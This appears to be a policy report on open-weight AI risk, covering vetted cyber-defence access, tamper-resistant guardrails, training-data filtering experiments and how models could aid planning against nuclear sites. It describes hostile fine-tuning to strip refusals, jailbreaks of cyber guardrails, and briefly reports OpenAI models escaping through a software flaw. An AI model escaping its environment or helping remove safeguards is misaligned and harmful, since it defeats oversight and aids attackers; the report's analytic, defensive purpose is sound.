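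The case also cannot show how much attackers gain from open weights, because the attackers were closed models whose developer had deliberately weakened their guardrails.

### Vetted access to closed models

A developer can instead offer verified defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions. If this worked perfectly, it would shorten only the defenders' search. In the example above, defenders would finish the repair after 60 days, and attackers would still need 100.

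OpenAI started such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI also fine-tuned a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the programme. It refuses legitimate security work less often and can check a compiled program for malicious code without its source code, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported.

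By October Anthropic had opened its own scheme much more widely. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking of suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and development of attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, with delays from high demand |
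| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Defense Access covers the work that Hugging Face needed to do. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its own programme only after the attack, so the difficulty in July came partly from a lack of preparation. Even a two-day wait is too long during an intrusion, so a defender would have to enrol beforehand.

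Anthropic warns that even after enrolling, approved users may find legitimate work blocked. Some organisations are exempt from its data retention requirement, but users must generally let Anthropic keep their data, so an investigator may have to send sensitive logs to another company. A security firm needs separate approval to use the programme for clients. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

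Governments can also interrupt access. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber guardrails, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Lawfare explained that Anthropic complied by cutting off all customers. These included the selected cyber defenders for whom it had reserved Mythos 5. A source quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that blunt restrictions could "slow patching".

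In return for these drawbacks, the developer can see what users do and stop misuse. Anthropic (2026) described misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of it involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is some evidence that tight restrictions on the strongest models work, though Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

A large company that plans ahead could probably get most of what it needs through vetted access. Open weights have a clearer advantage for defenders who can't share their data, don't qualify for a vetted-access programme, or live in a country that might lose access. They also help anyone who didn't enrol before an emergency, if they have somewhere to run the model.

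### Software, industrial equipment and biology

Software comes closest to meeting the conditions. OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product. OpenAI's staff first saw signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 July, and JFrog had fixed the flaw by 29 July, according to Forlini. Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for one new version of Artifactory listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. One quick repair is weak evidence about the average repair time, but it shows that a software company can respond within days.

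Customers who run a program on their own servers aren't protected by a repair until they install it. Publishing the repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then look for customers who haven't updated. Kimi K3's partial success at turning known flaws in Chrome's code into attacks suggests that open-weight models will make such attacks easier. Online services are easier to protect because their owners can repair them for every user at once.

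Software developers have a further advantage over attackers because they can find and remove flaws in their code before they release it. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software may lack the budget for a leading closed model, so a cheap open-weight one could help them a great deal. However, OpenAI found the Artifactory flaws with its own closed models, so the discovery is evidence that AI helps defenders, but not that they need open weights.

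Industrial equipment is harder to repair. The controllers that run pumps, turbines and power lines may stay in service for decades, and an operator often can't restart them without stopping the process, so updates may have to wait for a planned shutdown. The maker of an old controller may also have stopped providing updates. If a repair takes 300 days to write and install, the system in the earlier example is exposed for 260 days without the model. A model that halves both sides' preparation time raises this to 280 days, and attackers are ready 50 days sooner.

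Operators can compensate by isolating vulnerable equipment and watching for intruders, which they can do before a repair is available. De Gregorio lists detecting unusual activity and automating the response to attacks among the main defensive uses of AI, but warns that false alarms can overwhelm staff. Open-weight models are attractive for this work because operators can use them to analyse plans of their networks without sending the plans to anyone. Defenders in industry therefore gain more from detection than from finding flaws faster.

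Biology meets the conditions least well. Even if a model produces a vaccine design quickly, people may still need years to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine, which is why Dario Amodei fears that attackers will have the advantage.

Attackers also have to do slow physical work, and beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial rarely completed the central tasks. A trained biologist with a better model might need much less time.

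Some biological defences, such as screening DNA orders, work before an outbreak, but they do not depend on everyone having a powerful model. Most organisations that develop vaccines are companies or institutes whose identity the developer of a closed model could verify. Open weights therefore seem to add less to defence in biology than in software, while a mistaken release could do far more harm.

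### The reply from supporters of open release

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that restrictions constrain only defenders. He told Forlini that attackers already use AI agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give them to more than just the biggest companies. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Commenting on Amodei's position, the law firm Mishcon de Reya said that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors.

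The premise has support. In July the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack outside a test. OpenAI also expects advanced cyber capability to spread beyond a few American laboratories before long.

The reply is most convincing for capable attackers, who can jailbreak a closed model, steal one or train their own. A petty criminal may be unable to do any of these and use whatever is free. A new open-weight release could give that person a level of ability they didn't have before.

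The effect of restricting access also depends on timing. As long as open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability, vetted defenders can repair flaws before most attackers have an equivalent model. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, further restrictions mainly leave defenders outside the vetting programmes worse equipped.

The reply does not extend easily to biology. The letter published by Nvidia argues that defenders need comparable models for cybersecurity, and it never mentions biology. Defenders can use a model to inspect computer systems that attackers might target with it, but there is no equally quick way to protect people from a new virus.

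### Safety research on open weights

Researchers also use open weights to make future models safer. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The weights let researchers examine a model's internal activity, alter it and repeat one another's experiments without asking its developer.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) shows that testing a model with its guardrails in place can badly understate the danger. Regulators and developers can use that finding when they judge the next release. Outsiders who could only send prompts to the models could not have run the experiment, because it required removing the guardrails and comparing the results.

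Part of the benefit is understanding a problem that open release creates, since ordinary users of a closed model cannot edit its weights. But the research also applies to closed models, whose weights someone might steal. Attackers can use some of the same results. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals depend largely on one internal pattern, which helps explain why safety training is fragile but also identifies what to change to remove refusals.

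Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Companies can experiment on their own closed models, and the British and American institutes have tested some of them with system-level guardrails switched off. But such work requires the developer's cooperation, and few outsiders can check the results.

Safety researchers don't always need the most powerful model. "The Safety Gap Toolkit" tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, neither of which is near the frontier now, and found that the danger from removing refusals generally grew with model size. That finding applies to newer models too, although reaching it required models of several sizes. Safety research is therefore a strong reason to keep publishing capable models, but a weaker reason to publish a model that has already shown dangerous abilities in tests.

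## Whether guardrails can be built to survive release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the guardrails trained into the model stay with every copy. Tamper resistance is how well such a guardrail survives deliberate changes to the weights. No guardrail can survive unlimited retraining, so researchers try to make removal require more resources than most attackers have. They have pursued three aims.

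One approach is to make refusals harder to remove. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, but its developer trains it, for example by simulating attacks on its weights, so that tampering is less likely to bring that knowledge out. Researchers then test the finished model by tampering with it and grading how harmful its answers become.

Another approach, called unlearning, is to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. A model that had really lost the knowledge would be of little use to an attacker even without refusals. But facts are spread across the weights and can't simply be deleted, so common methods disrupt the internal activity that hazardous text produces. Researchers test the model with factual questions, then measure how much retraining brings the score back up.

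Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker can often restore suppressed knowledge quickly but would have to teach the model missing knowledge from the beginning. Researchers test filtering the same way they test unlearning, except that they also need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Training both models from scratch is expensive, so the published experiments have used fairly small ones.

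### Hardened refusals under a common test

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to harden refusals and often report good results. Hossain and colleagues found that the inventors of four well-known methods had used no safety test in common to evaluate them. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but even the best of these defences have withstood only several hundred training steps in independent attacks.

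Part of this gap may arise from comparing training steps with training examples. Each step processes a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples in batches of 16 amount to 625 steps. But part of the gap is real, because a defence that withstands one version of an attack may fail when someone changes a setting.

The models in TamperBench included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened by the inventors of different methods. After malicious tampering, the ordinary model's average harm score was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version hardened with a method called CRL had the same average, though it did slightly better after harmless adaptation, scoring 0.26 instead of 0.35. TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR version answered only about 18% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45%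 for the original. Some of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then made 21 more hardened models themselves by applying seven methods to each of three models. Four of the methods left the average harm score within 0.04 of the ordinary model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' general-knowledge scores from about 40% to below 10%, yet tampering still raised those models' average harm scores to at least 0.70.

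The methods did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With carefully chosen settings, one of them cut Qwen3-8B's harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing that a few contain harmful text. But a deliberate attacker has no reason to choose the weaker attack, and the same hardened models all scored at least 0.82 after a full-strength one.

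### Filtering biology out of a model

Unlearning has had similar trouble. According to Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, defences added after the main training usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. This is probably because they hide knowledge more than they erase it, so a little retraining can recover it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering does better. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their training text and in any defences added afterwards.

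The researchers filtered the training data to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the models. They used an AI model to draw up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific documents, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. This flagged about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The stronger filter removed every flagged document. The weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless, so only about 5% of that stage's documents were removed. Filtering increased the computing power needed for training by less than 1%.

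To measure what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test whose questions are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. They found that someone who knew no biology could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

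The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. However, the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original biology test right, and other models of the same size were already more capable. Filtering might cause a loss of ability in stronger models that doesn't show up in models this weak.

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with defences added after training. But interfering with the filtered models' internal signals raised their scores on the multiple-choice questions, although not on the harder version, so this attack may have improved their guessing more than their knowledge.

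The difference was clearest after harmless retraining. Before any tampering, an unlearning method called circuit breaking suppressed biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. When the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. A business that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore much less likely to undo the protection by accident.

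O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at spotting likely answers.

### When someone supplies the missing text

A model can use information that it never learned if a user puts it in the prompt or a search tool finds it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when they were given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but only until someone tampered with the model. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

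This weakens filtering less than it might seem to. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it. The test was easy because each abstract contained the answer. An untrained attacker would more often need help working out which papers matter, whether they are reliable and how their findings fit together.

A model that knows nothing about a field may also be bad at searching for information about it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than other people do, and they expect the same of models, but they knew of no one who had tested this on a large model. If they are right, filtering the training data would still hinder a model with a search tool, at least on complicated tasks. It would hinder the model least where the dangerous facts are easy to find and understand.

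### How much retraining is enough

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which a determined person could rent. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Computing power is therefore a weak barrier, even for a filtered model.

Finding suitable training text may be a stronger barrier to retraining. The biology test and the collection of documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining belong to a larger set that cost over $200,000 to make. That set is fairly harmless, and a dangerous one might take more expertise to assemble. So filtering should work best against beginners, who wouldn't know what to teach the model. A trained biologist could choose the text but also needs the model's help less. But if one group with the right expertise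 published its retrained copy, beginners could download it.

The more recent *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a far less reassuring figure. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with up to about 1 billion weights, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. The largest filtered model needed retraining on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to catch up with an unfiltered one.

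That is one three-thousandth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next words of a medical paper. A model can improve at that by picking up vocabulary and style before it has learned many facts. The experiments also used models of different sizes and covered different subjects. Resistance to 300 million tokens is a result for one set of models on one kind of test, so other developers can't assume that their own filtering will do as well.

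Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to strengthen filtering. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the medical documents they had removed to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows the result for their largest model.

| Defence | Medical text needed to catch up with the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| The same filtering, with unlearning afterwards | 0.15 million tokens |
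| Filtering out individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering out whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, the largest model needed about 20 times as much retraining and the smallest only 3 times as much, which suggests that suppression could become more effective as models get larger. It had little effect on the model's general ability but somewhat damaged its knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. The experiment shows that developers can improve on filtering, but 2 million tokens is still a tiny amount of text, so it doesn't show that they can make retraining expensive.

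The idea of filtering individual tokens from training data comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). If a useful article contains one hazardous passage, token filtering can remove that passage and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth.

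The figure of 7,000 measures how much the model failed to learn, not how hard it is to teach the model later. Token filtering was about ten times as robust against hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Rathi and Radford also addressed a worry that a model must know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

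Researchers have also begun to test filtering on specialised biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with 35 million to 3 billion weights, trained on protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and larger models tended to lose more of this ability. Their work on other proteins did not suffer. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute called filtering in such models effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

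### What nobody has shown yet

No published experiment has tested filtering on a model close to the size of the leading models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In several of these studies, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. But larger models also tend to learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would need much more thorough filters.

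The problem grows with the amount of training text. If a filter misses 1% of hazardous documents, a developer who trains on ten times as much text will let through ten times as many. Even scattered fragments can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A developer can filter out anything doubtful, but this also removes more harmless text. Filters also have to work in many languages, and on images as well as text.

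OpenAI filtered some training data for gpt-oss, a leading open-weight model, but its own researchers found the filtering ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. The filtering may have been badly suited to the task or not thorough enough. Outsiders can rarely tell, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

Some knowledge is both useful and dangerous, and filtering it out of the training data removes it for both uses. Research so far suggests that filtering is more durable when it removes a whole field rather than a narrow topic, so protection may require removing a lot that scientists need. A vaccine laboratory could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning its own copy of the model, but an attacker with the same documents could do so too.

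Programming skill is harder still to filter out. The skill that lets a model find and fix flaws in software also helps it exploit them, and few people would want a general-purpose model that couldn't write code. Removing texts about hacking might not help much either. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra hacking practice, its scores barely improved, which suggests that a model's strength at cyberattacks depends more on general ability than on specialised texts. Filtering may therefore be least effective for cybersecurity, where open-weight models have advanced most visibly.

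Filtering is also unlikely to change how a model behaves. In experiments that O'Brien and colleagues review, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make it harder to turn models toxic. They suspect that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory procedure but very little to be abusive. For similar reasons, filtering offers little protection against harassment, fraud or encouragement to violence. It is poorly suited to nuclear security for a different reason. Much of the sensitive information looks harmless until someone assembles it.

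### Which measures the UK institute puts first

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews about a dozen measures and recommends two in particular: filtering the training data to reduce the risk of a release, and full-access audits to measure the risk that remains. In a full-access audit, testers have the weights and try to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. The institute describes its ratings of the measures as the best guesses of its technical staff and says further research could change them.

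The staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so they were partly rating their own work. Choosing filtering is still reasonable for biology, where it has clearly outlasted the alternatives. Filtering is harder to defend as a general priority because it does so little for cybersecurity.

Full-access audits are the stronger of the two choices because they apply to every kind of danger. They can also reveal when filtering has failed, as OpenAI's tests did. Testers may prove that a model is dangerous, but they can never prove that it is safe, because they can only try the attacks they think of. An audit also protects people only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel a release after a bad result.

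The institute also includes staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for problems. Casper and colleagues describe several intermediate steps, such as giving the model to a limited group, or publishing most of it and keeping some layers on the developer's own servers. Keeping layers back makes the model slower to use, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct them. Encrypting the weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than any leading language model has.

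Staged release gives a developer time to find faults and reconsider, but it does not strengthen the guardrails. Someone who plans to misuse the model can behave well during the trial or wait for the final stage.

### What developers say they do

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues chose ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released that year, each from a different developer. They read the models' technical documents to find out which safeguards the developers reported.

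| Measure | Developers whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering data for safety | IBM in a full section; Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in a paragraph; Alibaba and Google in one to three sentences |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Testing a deliberately altered copy | OpenAI |
| Staged release | None |
| Marking or tracing copies of the model | None |

The documents for models from DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu), LG and GSAI-ML (the developer of LLaDA) mentioned none of the five measures. A developer may use a measure without reporting it, so the table shows how much outsiders can learn, not how careful each company is. The table probably overstates how common filtering is, because some of the passages counted as filtering describe the choice of examples for later safety training. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have also published separate, optional filters that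 users can run alongside their models.

OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss once its refusals were gone, not how hard they were to remove. People have since published hundreds of copies of the model without refusals, according to Özcan and colleagues. Adam Hadley proposes testing how hard guardrails are to remove. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, notes that developers measure safety privately, by their own standards, and need not publish the results.

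Casper and colleagues think that companies currently gain little commercially from building durable safeguards into open-weight models, and that without common tests a superficial safeguard can pass for a good one. A company that published a poor result could also look worse than a competitor that never ran the test.

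## What a model could change in the protection of nuclear sites

Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. A model with its guardrails removed might write useful attack code for a terrorist group, but to cause a nuclear disaster the group would usually also have to reach material or equipment behind fences, locks and armed guards. A model can't get the group past these barriers, though it might help them choose a site and prepare for what they would find there. The published evidence on how much this would help is mostly expert judgement.

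### Theft and sabotage

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), nuclear security experts consistently ranked two outcomes as the worst: theft of material usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage that releases enough radiation to severely harm people and the environment.

Theft ranks so high because nuclear material is harder to get than knowledge. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that a group without state backing probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon. Such a group might build a crude device from public information, but only if it had the material, most of which is in highly secure facilities. Lackner and Kara therefore treat access to material as the main bottleneck. A chatbot that answered questions about weapon design would do little for a group without the material.

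An international treaty, the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, sorts nuclear material into categories. Category I, the most sensitive, covers unirradiated material, which broadly means material that has not been used in a reactor. It starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is under 1% in natural uranium. Most nuclear power plants run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, so their fuel falls outside Category I.

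The main security concern at nuclear power plants is sabotage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and monitors civilian nuclear energy, uses the term "unacceptable radiological consequences" for harm serious enough to require security measures. Each country sets its own threshold, but Lackner and Kara say it generally means harm to people outside the site. They cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which still has significant effects, to show how bad a large release of radioactive material can be.

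### How operators protect their sites

Operators rely on defence in depth, or several independent layers of protection around the same target, so an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others. Operators also follow a graded approach, which reserves the strictest protection for the targets that could cause the most harm. For example, a store of Category I material needs far more protection than a laboratory with a tiny sample.

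During an attack, a site has to detect the attackers, delay them and respond in time, and each task depends on the others. Suppose the barriers take 15 minutes to get through and guards need 10 minutes to arrive. The guards will be in time only if an alarm sounds within the first 5 minutes. The same logic applies to computer systems, and operators also keep some critical controls disconnected from outside networks.

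Most countries' rules draw on the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), which the agency is now revising. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, argues in *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) that hardly anyone writing the 2011 text foresaw how AI, drones and cyberattacks would change the threat.

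Secrecy also protects a site. Operators restrict details of layouts, transport schedules and security systems because an attacker who lacks them has to guess. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015) explains that confidentiality makes an attack on physical protection more difficult or uncertain, and that an attacker who obtained a site's protection plan would be more likely to succeed. A model could weaken this part of a site's protection even if the physical barriers stayed intact.

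### The 2025 workshops

The main public findings on this risk come from a project by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organisation, and the Frontier Model Forum. They held two virtual meetings with AI developers and nuclear security experts, in July and October 2025, and consulted other experts separately. A half-day meeting and a panel discussion followed in Vienna in December. According to VCDNP, the panel's speakers came from the Forum, the Austrian Institute of Technology, INTERPOL and the IAEA.

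The participants discussed which abilities of AI models would most help someone plan a theft or sabotage, how nuclear security differs from cybersecurity and the protection of other infrastructure, and which measures would reduce the risk. They considered general-purpose models, including agents that carry out tasks on their own. They left out weapon design, which would have required classified information, and attacks on the AI systems that nuclear sites use. VCDNP covered AI inside facilities at a separate workshop that October, which it describes in *Nuclear Security in a Changing World* (2025).

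The project did not include an experiment comparing people with and without a model, as researchers have done in biology. Its findings are informed opinions about what models might do, and the Frontier Model Forum calls them preliminary. They are also very general. The Forum says on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that it publishes such material only after expert review, because publication could help attackers. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether a vague finding rests on strong evidence that the Forum withheld or on very little evidence.

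The Forum paid for the workshops, and its members sell AI models. Lackner and Kara describe their report as independent research, but VCDNP listed Kara as the Forum's AI safety manager when he spoke on the December panel. The report's conclusion that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear security community suits the Forum's members. But Lackner is a former IAEA nuclear security officer, and the project's account of how sites are protected matches the agency's guidance. The funding is therefore a better reason to question how the report divides responsibility than how it describes the risk.

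### Choosing a target, planning and carrying out an attack

Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases: choosing a target, making a plan and acquiring the skills it needs, and carrying it out. The workshop participants generally agreed that a model would help most with choosing and planning, because both consist largely of finding and understanding information.

Even a small improvement in choosing a target could matter. If an attacker had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success at each of 99 sites and a 1 in 1,000 chance at one other, picking a site at random would give a chance of about 1.1 in 10,000. Identifying the weakest site would make success about nine times as likely, even though no site had become weaker. Lackner and Kara likewise report that models seem more likely to help attackers find a suitably weak target, and find it faster, than to give them new kinds of attack.

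A model could help a group with planning by explaining technical subjects that would otherwise require a specialist. It could also criticise a plan or help write convincing messages to deceive a site's staff. These abilities are not specific to nuclear sites. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that AI would probably speed up existing threats to nuclear sites more than create new ones.

A model would help less once an attack is under way. Lackner and Kara expect attackers would still need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk facilities. A model could help with a supporting cyberattack, for example by writing code that exploits a known flaw. The workshop experts may have given this too little weight, because their main meetings came before the large gains in models' cyber abilities in April 2026. Kimi K3 later succeeded against an undefended simulated company network, but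 that result is weak evidence about attacks on control systems isolated from outside networks.

### Harmless records that become sensitive together

The experts' main concern was that a model can draw conclusions from a great many public records at once. A collection of records can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose, for example, that an anonymous blogger lives in a city of 400,000 people. One post mentions that she is a vet, which leaves 400 candidates. Another mentions twins, which leaves eight, and a third says that she grew up abroad, which leaves one. Each post alone would fit hundreds or thousands of people, so she might reasonably have thought each one safe to publish.

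Nuclear operators have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They and their regulators publish licence applications, environmental assessments and other documents, partly so that the public can judge whether a site is safe. More material comes out in legal proceedings. Speakers on the December panel thought that the amount of public information distinguished the nuclear sector from other critical infrastructure. Reviewers may have found nothing sensitive in any single document, but when they see one document at a time they can't easily judge what it would add to all the others.

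This problem is older than language models. *Sensitive Nuclear Information* (Bowen and Hobbs, 2014) found that such information was hard to protect because it was so varied, belonged to so many communities and could spread in so many ways. A 2015 IAEA guide advised countries to consider treating harmless information as sensitive if combining it with other harmless information could reveal a secret. The guide's draft replacement, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (IAEA, 2025), gives more attention to such combinations. It explains that the relationship between harmless items can give an attacker the missing context, and warns that the person assessing a document may not realise how useful it would be to an attacker.

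A model can make a first pass through a large collection of documents much faster than a person can, and it can explain the technical terms as it goes. In the past, according to the Frontier Model Forum, people often had to request records and then collate them by hand. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, to read 1,000 documents of 50,000 words each. They would also need enough technical knowledge to notice which details mattered and enough memory to connect remarks in different documents.

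Gathering the documents is only part of the task. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, by StJohn-Green and a co-author, distinguishes it from inference, in which someone uses fragments to work out a fact that appears in none of them. The paper argues that older security practice treats information too much like nuclear material, as though it were safe as long as the document stayed locked up. An attacker who can reconstruct the contents from other sources doesn't need the document. The argument about secrecy is sound, but the paper's description of what language models can infer is very close to the Forum's wording, so it provides little independent confirmation.

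No one knows how often a model's inferences would be right. Models sometimes produce false statements that sound confident, and a wrong conclusion about a site could ruin an attack. An attacker could check a conclusion only by approaching the site or someone who works there, which risks discovery. The danger is greatest where public documents describe a site accurately and in detail, because the model then has less to infer.

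Operators can publish less in future, but they can't do much about what is already public. The draft IAEA guide warns that restricting information again may be impossible or ineffective once it has spread widely. Developers can't recall published weights either, so someone with private copies of the records and the weights can keep using them together for years. A newer model may also find connections in old records that an earlier one missed.

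### Is any of this new?

Some of the workshop experts pointed out that earlier technologies could also sift large amounts of data quickly, so Lackner and Kara leave open how much the newest models add. Their doubt is reasonable, because search engines have long been able to find a phrase in millions of pages, and attackers could already use older open-weight models to summarise and compare documents. One more release might therefore add little risk.

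But that argument is about whether to publish a particular model, and it does little to reassure a site's operator. The site has to withstand an attacker who uses every available tool, whichever release gave the attacker the advantage. Older tools also left more of the work to people. A search engine returns documents containing the words someone thought to search for, whereas a language model can connect two descriptions of the same thing that share no words.

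The more important reply is that physical barriers remain. The Frontier Model Forum says that these barriers, together with mature security practices, "substantially mitigate" the risk from AI and give nuclear security an advantage over biology and cybersecurity. A better-informed attacker may be more efficient but still has to get through the same doors and past the same guards.

Past incidents support this reply. According to NTI, nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known involved an insider. In 2014, for example, an insider sabotaged a reactor at the Doel power plant in Belgium, and investigators never identified the culprit. Insiders have permission to enter and their colleagues' trust, know the systems, and can wait for months. A model might give an outsider some of that knowledge, but none of the permission or trust. Better-informed outsiders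 also add less risk at sites that already prepare for insiders, because those sites plan for attackers who know the systems.

These cases are a weak guide to what outsiders might do with better information. Outsiders who gave up while planning would not appear in the record, and some may have given up because they lacked the kind of help a model offers. A model could also help outsiders identify, deceive or recruit an insider, which the Forum and the VCDNP paper both describe as a risk. Physical barriers do not stop every outsider. NTI warns that drones can bypass traditional protection, although Lackner and Kara still think an attacker would probably need physical access at the highest-risk sites.

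### A worked example

How much a model could change depends on why an attack would otherwise fail. Suppose an attacker needs a workable plan, must not be caught out by anything the site has kept secret, and must then defeat physical barriers that would work even against someone who knew all about them. The chance of success is

chance of a workable plan × chance that secrecy does not defeat the attacker × chance of getting past the physical barriers.

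The numbers in this example are invented. At site A, secrecy adds no protection, but a fully informed attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting past the barriers. Site B has weaker barriers, and a fully informed attacker has a 1% chance of getting past them, but secrecy stops 90% of attackers who have a workable plan. If an attacker has a 10% chance of making a workable plan, the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 at either site.

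Now suppose a model raises the chance of a workable plan from 10% to 30%. It may also reveal enough of site B's secrets that secrecy stops only half of such attackers. The last column gives the upper limit, which assumes an attacker with a perfect plan who knows every secret.

| Site | Chance of success without the model | With better planning | With better planning and some secrets revealed | With a perfect plan and no secrets left |
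|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong barriers, no reliance on secrecy | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| B: weaker barriers, heavy reliance on secrecy | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |

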